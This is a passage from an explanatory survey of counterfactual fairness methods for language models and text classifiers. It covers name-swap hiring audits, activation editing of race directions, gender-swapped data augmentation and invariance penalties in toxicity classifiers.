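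The last column matters more for equal treatment than the overall gap in acceptance rates. GPT-oss-120b had no significant gap, but changing the name changed its decision in 2,803 pairs. Because it accepted only 13% of profiles, this means it would have rejected about 45% of the candidates it accepted if they had used the other name. Gemma-4-31B had a significant gap, but its decision changed in only a fifth as many pairs. An employer that cares about equal acceptance rates would prefer GPT-oss-120b, while one that wants each applicant's result to be independent of the name would prefer Gemma. Kusner and colleagues made their definition apply to each person separately because changes like these can cancel out across a group.

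Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race. The audit always paired a Black name with a white one, so it did not measure how often a decision would change between two white names. Keita and colleagues note that models can give different answers even to identical requests.

Evidence on gender is less consistent. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, ten of the twelve later models accepted women more often than men, by as much as 5.8 points. But Keita and colleagues found that all five models they tested estimated higher average salaries for men. They had filled in 2,484 anonymised résumés in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher, depending on the model and on whether the prompt told it to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

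Much of that difference came from wording, as the female versions contained words such as "empathetic" and the male ones words such as "decisive". Keita and colleagues therefore gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often for interviews in one study, but in the other it gave higher salary estimates to the male versions with their original wording.

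Other experiments suggest that the setting matters as much as the model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to favour white ones. That differs from what Karvonen and Marks found when they deleted Meta's passages on diversity, perhaps because these models received explicit demographic labels and not just names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names in job applications, loan applications and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing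 the names.

### Cues that stay when the name changes

In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of dialect, which stays the same when only an applicant's name is changed. They gave language models of that period text in African American English and in standard American English. According to Keita and colleagues, the models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and instructions to be fair hid the bias without removing it. A model could therefore favour Black names while marking down Black speech, and an audit that changed only the names would detect only the bias in favour of Black names.

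College affiliation is another such cue. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also cites a study of nine open models in which the prose of résumés revealed applicants' identities even after researchers removed identifying details. Deleting names from applications is a form of fairness through unawareness, which can fail when other details reveal the protected attribute.

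These results give the philosophers' objection some practical support, since the cues that a name swap leaves unchanged are among the things they say make up race. They also complicate the reply about perceived race, because researchers need to know what a model perceives. Keita and colleagues signalled each applicant's group through names, languages and memberships together, and asked four models to identify it. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for white versions, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. For these models, comparing the Black and white versions was therefore closer to comparing a Black applicant with one whose race was unspecified.

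### Editing the direction for race or sex

An employer that downloads a model may not want to retrain it on paired prompts, but it can change the model's computation as it runs. Karvonen and Marks did this by editing activations. Their method assumes that a model represents race along a particular direction in the space of its activations, and likewise for gender. For each layer they took these steps:

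1. Run the model on artificial prompts about people in each of the two groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₀.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its usual variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₁·u + r₀·u).
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation v with

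v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The product v·u measures how far an activation v lies along the direction u. Suppose white names average 3 on this scale and Black names average 1, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves to 2, and so does one at 1.3. The part of the activation at right angles to u stays the same. The two versions of a résumé then match along u, but information about race elsewhere in the activations could still make the outputs differ.

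On four open models, the edit usually reduced gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5, in the same realistic prompts where written instructions had failed. It also reduced the bias from college affiliations, although the artificial prompts contained none. This suggests that the models respond to names and colleges partly through a shared representation of race. If so, developers can reduce the bias from several cues by editing that representation. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan on two smaller models removed only about half of the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

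They also found that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points in simple prompts, but in realistic prompts it rose from 53.5% to 67.0% for Gemma-3 12B and fell from 39.7% to 32.9% for Mistral Small.

Karvonen and Marks attribute these larger shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain Gemma's shift. The largest average gap they found in any condition was 12 points. Even a gap that large would put the two groups at about 47.5% and 59.5% before the edit, and the new rate is higher than both. The edit made the model treat the groups alike but also made it more lenient towards everyone, so an employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust for the higher rate.

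### Steering with counterfactuals that a model wrote

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, used a related method to compare two ways of building the counterfactual. They tested TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, on urinary infections in young children and on reoffending among defendants in the COMPAS data, but did not study hiring.

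In one version, they changed only a person's recorded race. In the other, they asked a small language model to rewrite the record as if the person were of a different race, changing only features that race could plausibly have affected. They gave the model no causal rules, but discarded rewritten records that broke relationships a discovery algorithm had found in the data. This removed 32% of the rewritten records for infections and 23% for reoffending.

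They then recorded TabPFN's activations on the real and altered records, took the difference as a steering vector, and added a multiple of it during new predictions. The table gives the results for the multiple they chose. The effect of race is the average change in predicted probability between a real record and its counterfactual.

| Source of the vector | Tested on | Change in effect of race | Change in accuracy (points) |
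|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, race switched | Infections | −0.154 | −5.5 |
| Infections, race switched | Reoffending | −0.089 | −4.3 |
| Reoffending, race switched | Reoffending | +0.165 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| Reoffending, race switched | Infections | −0.125 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Infections, rewritten record | Infections | −0.021 | 0 |
| Infections, rewritten record | Reoffending | −0.018 | −2.0 |
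| Reoffending, rewritten record | Reoffending | −0.046 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Reoffending, rewritten record | Infections | −0.088 | 0 |

Vectors from rewritten records generally had smaller effects and lowered accuracy less. One vector from switched records made unfairness worse on the data it was derived from. Anderson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the other features, many of them correlated with race, had stayed the same. They caution that the two sets of counterfactuals also differed in size and filtering. Disabling the layer they steered had reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%, so it is doubtful that this layer was the main place where the model used race.

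The language model in this experiment had to select a white counterpart for Jamal. That choice relied on unstated assumptions about race, which the developer may find hard to identify.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, leave more of the decision to the user. In their example, an analyst wants fictional applicants to test an employment service. The analyst supplies each person's sex and age, and a language model writes a story that includes education, employment and salary. The analyst can remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary while keeping the effects that pass through education. The method estimates the relationships from population data, removes the chosen effects, and guides the model to express the adjusted attributes in the story. This makes the value judgement explicit, but it depends on the modularity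 that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject, because the analyst must be able to remove one path without changing the others.

### Constraining each word as the model writes

A third way to impose equality works on the model's output. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and give every possible next token a score. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the model on two versions of the prompt at once, the original and a copy with neutral markers in place of sensitive words. At each step they blend the two sets of scores:

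blended score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × masked score.

They then keep only tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold in both the blended and masked versions, and pick the next token from those.

Suppose the model would answer "yes" with probability 0.8 for one applicant and 0.5 for another with the same qualifications. With the names masked, the probability is 0.6 for both. The scores correspond to the log-odds. With λ = 0.6, close to the value Fayyazi and colleagues chose, the blended probabilities are about 0.69 and 0.56, so the gap falls from 30 points to 13. Only λ = 1 closes the gap, and then the original prompt has no influence on the scores.

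On a hiring dataset, the method reduced the difference in selection rates between groups by a little over a third, from 0.184 to 0.118 for LLaMA-2-13B and from 0.173 to 0.112 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge tests fell by at most 0.4 points, and the models generated text about 10% more slowly. Both models are old and small by 2026 standards.

Fayyazi and colleagues also prove that the correct next token will, on average, remain among the permitted ones at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. This does not guarantee that two applicants will get the same answer.

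The method also needs a person or program to find the sensitive words before masking them. If an applicant's cover letter is in African American English and nobody has marked the dialect as sensitive, both versions of the prompt contain it, so blending their scores does not remove its effect.

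## Training sentences with the gender swapped

Changing the name on an application tests whether a model reacts to it. Developers can make the same kind of change to the training data, so that the model is less likely to learn to react. Two groups independently proposed doing this with gendered words in 2018: Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, and Lu, Wu and colleagues, in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, who called the method counterfactual data augmentation. Both groups studied coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing.

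### One sentence, step by step

Take this training sentence for a coreference system:

The nurse called the doctor because she needed him to sign her form.

Its label records that "she" and "her" refer to the nurse and "him" to the doctor. Augmentation takes four steps.

1. Find the gendered words. A program checks the sentence against a list of pairs, such as he/she and king/queen, and finds "she", "him" and "her".
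2. Swap them. The copy reads "The nurse called the doctor because he needed her to sign his form." Since "her" can become either "him" or "his", the program also has to know which part of speech it is.
3. Keep the label. The first and third pronouns still refer to the nurse, and the second to the doctor.
4. Train on both sentences.

If D is the original dataset, x a sentence, y its label and c the swap, the new dataset is

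D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}.

Suppose the training text contains 300 sentences in which a pronoun refers to a nurse or a doctor.

| | Nurse, "she" | Nurse, "he" | Doctor, "she" | Doctor, "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 90 | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Swapped copies | 10 | 90 | 160 | 40 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

In the original sentences, "she" refers to a nurse 69% of the time and "he" 6% of the time. In the combined set, each pronoun refers to a nurse one third of the time. Doctors still appear twice as often as nurses, but the pronoun no longer helps predict the occupation.

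If the program finds and swaps every gendered word, augmentation guarantees that both versions of each sentence carry the same labels equally often. A model with the lowest possible error on the combined data would therefore treat the two versions alike. Augmentation still does not guarantee equal outputs, because real models have higher error than this and the data do not determine how they will treat sentences unlike those in training. Unlike an invariance penalty, augmentation never compares the model's two outputs, so developers have to check them separately.

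### Coreference systems in 2018

In OntoNotes, the standard training text for coreference, over 80% of the people referred to by gendered pronouns were male. To test whether systems had learned stereotypes from it, Zhao and colleagues wrote WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations in which a pronoun's gender is never evidence for the right answer. The correct answer links the pronoun to an occupation that mostly employs people of that gender in half of the sentences, and to one that mostly employs people of the other gender in the rest, according to US labour statistics.

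They replaced names with placeholders before swapping genders, so "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". The table shows F1 scores for the best system of the time on the harder sentences, which require world knowledge. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds.

| Training | Stereotyped sentences | Anti-stereotyped sentences | Gap | OntoNotes |
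|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 67.7 |
| Names hidden, swapped copies added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 66.2 |
| The same, with debiased word embeddings | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 66.3 |

The word embeddings in the last row are lists of numbers that represent words. The system had taken them from another source, and they already had gender associations of their own. On a separate set of test sentences, all the changes together reduced the gap from 27.2 to 2.1.

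The average score on WinoBias barely changed because the system lost about as much on stereotyped sentences as it gained on the others. That pattern makes sense if the system had been guessing from gender. Its score on ordinary text fell by 1.5 points with swapped copies, but hiding the names had already lowered it by 1.3, so swapping added only about 0.2 points to the drop.

Lu and colleagues measured bias by giving a model pairs of sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she". For each occupation, they averaged the difference in how strongly the model linked the pronoun to the job, then averaged the size of these differences across occupations. Augmentation cut this measure by 66% in one coreference system and 68% in another, and neither F1 score changed by more than 0.2. In one system, combining augmentation with a correction to the embeddings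 after training reversed the bias, leaving it about two thirds of its original size but in favour of women.

They also tracked bias during training. Without augmentation, bias grew as the error fell, which one would expect if stereotypes help to predict the training text. Augmentation made it grow much less.

In a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, swapping every listed gendered word reduced bias by 85%, while a more careful version that avoided creating ungrammatical or false sentences reduced it by 46%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose by less than 1% in both cases. The 85% figure overstates the reduction because the test swapped the same words as the training did. But the careful version also left many sentences about men and women unchanged.

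### What a list of word pairs misses

The careful version of gender swapping leaves gendered words, including pronouns, unchanged when they refer to a named person, since swapping them could change "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth". In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out that if a sentence calls Tom a powerful executive, both the original and its copy then use "he". They argue that this strengthens the association between men and executives.

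The problem looks milder in the counts for doctors. Suppose 60 of the 160 sentences about male doctors include a name, and none of the sentences about female doctors do. The combined set then has 260 sentences about male doctors and 140 about female doctors, so the male share falls from 80% to 65% instead of 50%. The share would rise only if most of the sentences without names were about women.

They solved this by swapping names too. They paired 2,500 male and 2,500 female first names from US records, matching names that were similarly common and similarly tied to one gender. Without the gender criterion, the program could replace Taylor with John in a text where Taylor was already a man. If it ignored how common names were and replaced every James with the much rarer Sybil, "Sybil" would appear mostly in contexts that had been about men, and could itself become associated with men. They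 also swapped a random half of the documents instead of adding a swapped copy of every document, which keeps word frequencies more natural.

They tested the method on word embeddings, which give similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. One test measures how much more closely maths words are associated with male words than art words are, with 0 meaning no difference. In embeddings trained on news text, the score was 1.32 without treatment, 0.67 with ordinary augmentation and −0.19 with names swapped in half the documents. On Wikipedia, the scores were 1.64, 1.58 and 1.05, so ordinary augmentation made very little difference there.

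The word list can also be wrong. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word. "The manager said she was busy" becomes "The manageress said he was busy", and the model learns an outdated meaning from the copy. Other words, such as "breastfeed", have no counterpart, and a list of pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

#### Grammatical gender

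In many languages, changing a noun's gender means changing the words that agree with it. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". A program that swaps only the noun produces an ungrammatical sentence.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that analyses a sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must agree with it and writes their new forms. The program got about 90% of those forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

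They then trained language models on augmented text and compared the log-probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases. For "the good engineer" in Spanish, the masculine phrase's log-probability was higher by 3.7 with the original text, 3.8 with simple swapping and 2.0 with their method. (Their summary gives 6.2 for simple swapping, but the probabilities they list imply 3.8.) Simple swapping also made the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" more likely than the correct masculine phrase. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, their method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, though only by 1.2 in Italian. In "he is an engineer and a writer", the method may still change the engineer's gender but not the writer's, because it does not detect that both words refer to the same person.

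#### False sentences

Swapping the gender in a true sentence can make it false, even if the result is grammatical. A passage about Queen Victoria's marriage, for example, becomes one about a King Victor who never existed. This does little harm to a coreference system, since the pronouns still refer to the monarch and the label stays correct. But a language model has no separate label and learns to predict the text itself, so it learns the false statement too.

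Sometimes the label should change as well. A hateful sentence about women may no longer count as hate speech when it is about men, if the definition covers only attacks on minority or disadvantaged groups. In such cases, keeping the original label adds errors to the data.

#### Associations that survive indirectly

Even a perfect swap addresses only a word's links to gendered words. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two other methods, which aimed to remove gender from word embeddings. In the treated embeddings, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They then took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and split them into two clusters using an algorithm that had no gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5%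 accuracy for one method and 85.6% for the other. A résumé classifier could therefore still learn to prefer men from words that aren't explicitly gendered.

Augmentation has the same weakness as switching the group in the lender's records, which left the district unchanged. It equalises how often "nurse" appears with "he" and "she", but does not change how often "nurse" appears with "caregiver". Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that ordinary augmentation did not remove these clusters of associated words. Swapping names made the clusters 58% less distinct in news text and 39% less distinct in Wikipedia. Even then, a classifier trained on some of the most biased Wikipedia words could identify the original bias of the others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

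It is hard to say how low that number should be. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that "engineer" and "car" may be related for reasons that have little to do with gender, and that separating them would damage the model.

### Rewriting text without a word list

To avoid the errors of fixed word lists, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid 524 people to rewrite passages so that they referred to someone of a different gender, race or age. They used the resulting dataset, PANDA, which contains 98,583 rewritten passages, to train a model that rewrites text automatically. Where one rule-based program wrote "kiss him friends cheek", their model correctly wrote "his". The King Victor example also came from their model.

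Qian and colleagues applied the rewriting model to 160 gigabytes of text and trained a language model, FairBERTa, on the result. They compared it with RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on the original text. They then fine-tuned both models, training them further for a particular task, on either original or rewritten examples. To test the models, they rewrote the test examples and counted how often each model's prediction changed.

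| First training | Fine-tuning | Predictions that changed | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Original examples | 4.66% | 84.29 |
| Rewritten text | Original examples | 3.57% | 84.65 |
| Original text | Rewritten examples | 3.23% | 83.91 |
| Rewritten text | Rewritten examples | 3.19% | 84.09 |

This directly tests whether outputs are equal, and about one prediction in thirty still changed even when text was rewritten at both stages. The test was also fairly easy, because the same model rewrote the training text and the test examples. Once the fine-tuning examples had been rewritten, also rewriting the original 160 gigabytes of text made almost no difference, although it helped more in models trained on a tenth of that text.

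Other measures gave mixed results. One benchmark tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, and a score of 50% means no preference. On this benchmark, FairBERTa improved from 55.0% to 51.5% for gender but worsened from 53.9% to 57.6% for race. Qian and colleagues warn that their method weakens every association with a demographic group, including harmless ones.

### Tests on newer language models

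Recent results for ordinary augmentation are modest. *GRADIEND* (2025) reports that augmentation lowered GPT-2's preference for stereotypes on a similar benchmark from 62.6% to 61.5%, which is within the margin of error of about two points.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that swapped text can be unlike natural writing, and that training on it can then make a model worse at predicting language. They had a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the sentences about which the smaller model being trained was most uncertain. They report less bias than with ordinary augmentation and no loss of language ability in five models, but even the newest, Llama-3.2-1B, was small.

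Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results with larger models. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, they filtered out stereotypes and used language models to help balance references to gender, religion and age while checking grammar and context. This reduced the imbalances in the data, but models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks after fine-tuning on the improved text.

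Görge and colleagues also identify a flaw in many earlier experiments, which compare a model fine-tuned on balanced text with the same model before any fine-tuning. Some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than the balancing. A fair comparison needs a second model fine-tuned on the unbalanced text. Parihar and colleagues used the model before fine-tuning as a baseline, so this objection applies to their total reduction in bias, but not to their comparison with ordinary augmentation.

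### Whether the effect lasts

Qian and colleagues' results suggest that some of the benefit of balancing the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, can survive later stages. After fine-tuning on unaltered examples, FairBERTa changed its predictions less often than RoBERTa did.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, found something similar in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 with a different method. They first trained the models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying loans, then used them to make predictions about credit, employment and income. In most settings the predictions were fairer, with no significant loss of accuracy, and adding gender-swapped examples for the final task improved fairness further. Augmentation may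 therefore work better combined with other methods than alone.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) goes further, arguing that bias becomes fixed during pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change it, so models built on an unbiased base would stay essentially unbiased. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) offers some evidence that bias carries over. In coreference tasks, the correlation between models' original gender bias and their bias after prompting was at least 0.94. But prompting does not retrain a model, so this result cannot show what later training would do.

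Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through that later training. They asked successive versions to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify the workers' gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the pretrained version's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the pretrained model made half the workers in an occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76%.

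Word counts do not explain the shift. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and for most of the 15 occupations they referred to men more often than women. The differences between occupations persisted even as the overall share of women rose. Gadhia and colleagues did not test augmentation, but their results are evidence against the claim that an unbiased base model will stay unbiased. A developer who balanced every pronoun in the pretraining text would still have to retest the model after each later training stage.

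## A toxicity classifier and words that name groups

A model trained on text with balanced wording may still treat two versions of a sentence differently. An invariance penalty directly discourages this by adding a term to the loss that grows with the difference between the model's two outputs. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tested such a penalty on a classifier that judges whether online comments are toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. After ordinary training, the classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

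The classifier had learned from 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled by human raters. People use "gay" as an insult, so the word appeared relatively often in the toxic comments, and relying on it lowered the training error. Garg and colleagues avoided the dispute about what it means to change someone's race or sexuality, because they changed only the words in a comment, not anyone's identity.

### Measuring the gap

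They used a list of 50 terms that name groups. For a comment x that contains one of these terms, they swapped in the others and calculated

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over the swapped versions x′,

where f is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. The classifier scored "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28, the same sentence with "Muslim" at 0.46, and with "Christian" at 0.04. Using only these three swaps and "straight", the gap for "Some people are gay" is (0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.78.

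A dataset's gap is the average over all comments that contain a listed term. Garg and colleagues measured it on comments from a different forum that mentioned groups more often. They used only comments of up to ten words, in which a swap is more likely to make sense.

### Masking, augmentation and a penalty

They compared three remedies. Masking replaces every listed word with the same marker, so the classifier can see that a comment names a group but not which one. Augmentation adds copies of comments with the group words swapped. The invariance penalty pairs each training comment with a randomly swapped version of it and minimises

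loss = sum over comments of [error(f(x), y) + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|].

Here y is the rater's label and g is the logit, ln(f / (1 − f)), which is 0 when the probability is one half and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

For "Some people are gay", the original classifier's logit is ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89. For the version with "straight", it is −3.89, so the two differ by 7.78. The comment is not toxic, so the usual error is −ln(1 − 0.98) = 3.91. With λ = 5, the loss is 3.91 + 5 × 7.78, or about 42.8, and most of it comes from the penalty. If both versions scored 0.14, the penalty would be zero and the loss would be −ln(0.86) = 0.15. The error on "Some people are straight" would rise from 0.02 to 0.15, which is small compared with the fall from 3.91 to 0.15 on "Some people are gay".

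The penalty would also be zero if both versions scored 0.98, so it cannot by itself make the scores correct. The results for masking show how much this matters. Each column gives the scores for "Some people are" followed by the word at the top:

| Method | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Masking | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
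| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the masked classifier treats the first four groups equally by labelling all four sentences toxic. It had learned to associate the marker itself with toxicity. The classifier trained with the penalty gives all five sentences a low score.

None of the remedies made the classifier noticeably worse overall. The probability that it would score a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one stayed between 96.2% and 96.4%. But that figure covers all comments, including those that name no group, so it can hide changes in how well the classifier scores the ones that do.

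### Words left out of training

Garg and colleagues applied the remedies to 35 of the words and held out 12 others to test whether the equality extended to them. "Christian" was one of the held-out words, so its score still differed after masking. The table gives the gaps for non-toxic comments, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | Words used in training | Held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
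| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The strongest penalty removed almost 99% of the gap for the words it covered and about 16% for held-out words. Garg and colleagues point out that it generalised better than masking, but the improvement is small. The improvement also did not grow steadily with λ, since a penalty of 0.05 did better on held-out words than a penalty of 1. The classifier had learned to treat 35 particular words alike but very little about groups in general. A forum that used this method would have to keep adding words to its list.

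In Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, by contrast, one edit reduced the bias from both names and colleges, perhaps because their language models already linked both to race. Garg and colleagues' much smaller network could learn only from Wikipedia comments that "Christian" and "Muslim" are the same kind of word.

Augmentation barely helped even with the listed words. On non-toxic sentences built from templates, it increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Swapping "he" and "she" in every sentence balances the two words exactly, but with 35 words, a developer would have to make a copy of each comment with each of the other 34 to get the same balance. Otherwise, "gay" is still more strongly linked to toxicity than most of the other words are, because of the original comments.

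### Pairs that should get different scores

The remedies all assume that the two versions of a comment deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a counterexample. People commonly use the first as an insult but not the second, so a classifier that scores them equally will either miss an insult or flag a harmless remark. This is an asymmetric pair, a counterfactual pair whose members should receive different outputs. A classifier therefore needs selectivity, the ability to ignore a group word where it is irrelevant and use it where it matters.

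The penalty made the classifier worse at picking out toxic comments. With λ = 5, it missed 83 that the original classifier had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the group word was part of what made the comment toxic. None of the 20 did. Asymmetry therefore explains about a third of the new misses. The remaining 56 suggest that the penalty also removed information useful in ordinary cases.

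Garg and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. They reasoned that most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, whereas a toxic comment may depend on a stereotype about one group. The rule has exceptions, since a harmless mention of "black power" becomes "white power" after a swap. But the restriction failed because the penalty still shrank the gap on toxic comments, to which it had never been applied. The average gap on those comments was 0.241 after ordinary training and 0.029 with the restricted penalty at λ = 1.

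The classifier's word embeddings explain why. Garg and colleagues measured how similar the embeddings of the group words were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.25 after ordinary training. At λ = 5, it was 0.87 with the full penalty and 0.81 with the restricted one. Training had reduced the penalty by making the words nearly interchangeable. Since the classifier used the same embeddings for every comment, it could no longer distinguish the words well in toxic comments either.

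The penalty also changed how errors were distributed between groups. The true negative rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier correctly passes, and the true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that it catches. Garg and colleagues calculated the average difference in each rate between comments that mentioned different groups:

| Method | True negative gap | True positive gap |
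|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The strong penalty halved the gap for harmless comments but made protection from toxic ones less equal. The weak penalty narrowed both gaps slightly, though it left half of the original difference between swapped comments. A developer has to decide how much unequal protection to accept in return for fewer unfair flags.

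### Choosing which swaps to penalise

One response is to identify asymmetric pairs and exclude them from the penalty. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposed doing this with a language model, and Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*. They penalise a difference in outputs only if the language model assigns the swapped sentence at least as high a probability as the original. A sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries becomes less probable when "women" replaces "Mexicans", so the classifier is not penalised for scoring the two differently. The filter uses stereotypes that the language model has absorbed.

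Human judgements, made by the researchers themselves, gave the filter moderate support. In 500 posts where the original group word was the most probable, the researchers guessed it from four options 75% of the time. When they chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's meaning, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

On posts from the social network Gab, the filtered penalty lowered the average difference in logits for pairs that should match from 1.99 to 0.87, and preserved the classifier's F1 score for detecting hate at 73.3. Applying the penalty only to non-hateful posts left the difference at 1.98 and lowered the F1 score to 70.0.

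However, the difference also fell from 2.22 to 0.75 for stereotyped sentences, where the swap may change whether a sentence is hateful. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could equally be the problem Garg and colleagues found, where a penalty on some pairs also affected pairs the developers had meant to leave alone. The filter also works in only one direction. It would probably exclude changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight", but include the reverse, because the insult is the more common sentence.

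Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, augmented Dutch training data using the same filter and three other ways of producing swaps. They then tested the classifiers on short templates such as "hug [group]" and "destroy [group]", which should get the same result for every group. With all four methods, the gap fell from 0.36 to about 0.01 or less on non-toxic templates but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic ones.

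Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. Another possible explanation is that the original classifier flagged so much that it treated most hostile sentences alike. It caught 91% of the offensive posts in the test data, while the augmented versions caught about 80% and raised fewer false alarms. A classifier that flags fewer comments can catch attacks on different groups less equally. The average gap over all templates fell with every method, so a developer who looked only at the average would not notice this problem.

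### Whether the text causes the label

Garg and colleagues could write counterfactual pairs because it is easy to swap one word. Rewriting a product review so that only its sentiment changes is much harder. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied how to train for this kind of equality without pairs. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if

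f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)),

where Z is the feature that should not matter and X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. The developer needs only a record of Z for each existing text, such as a star rating as a sign of its sentiment.

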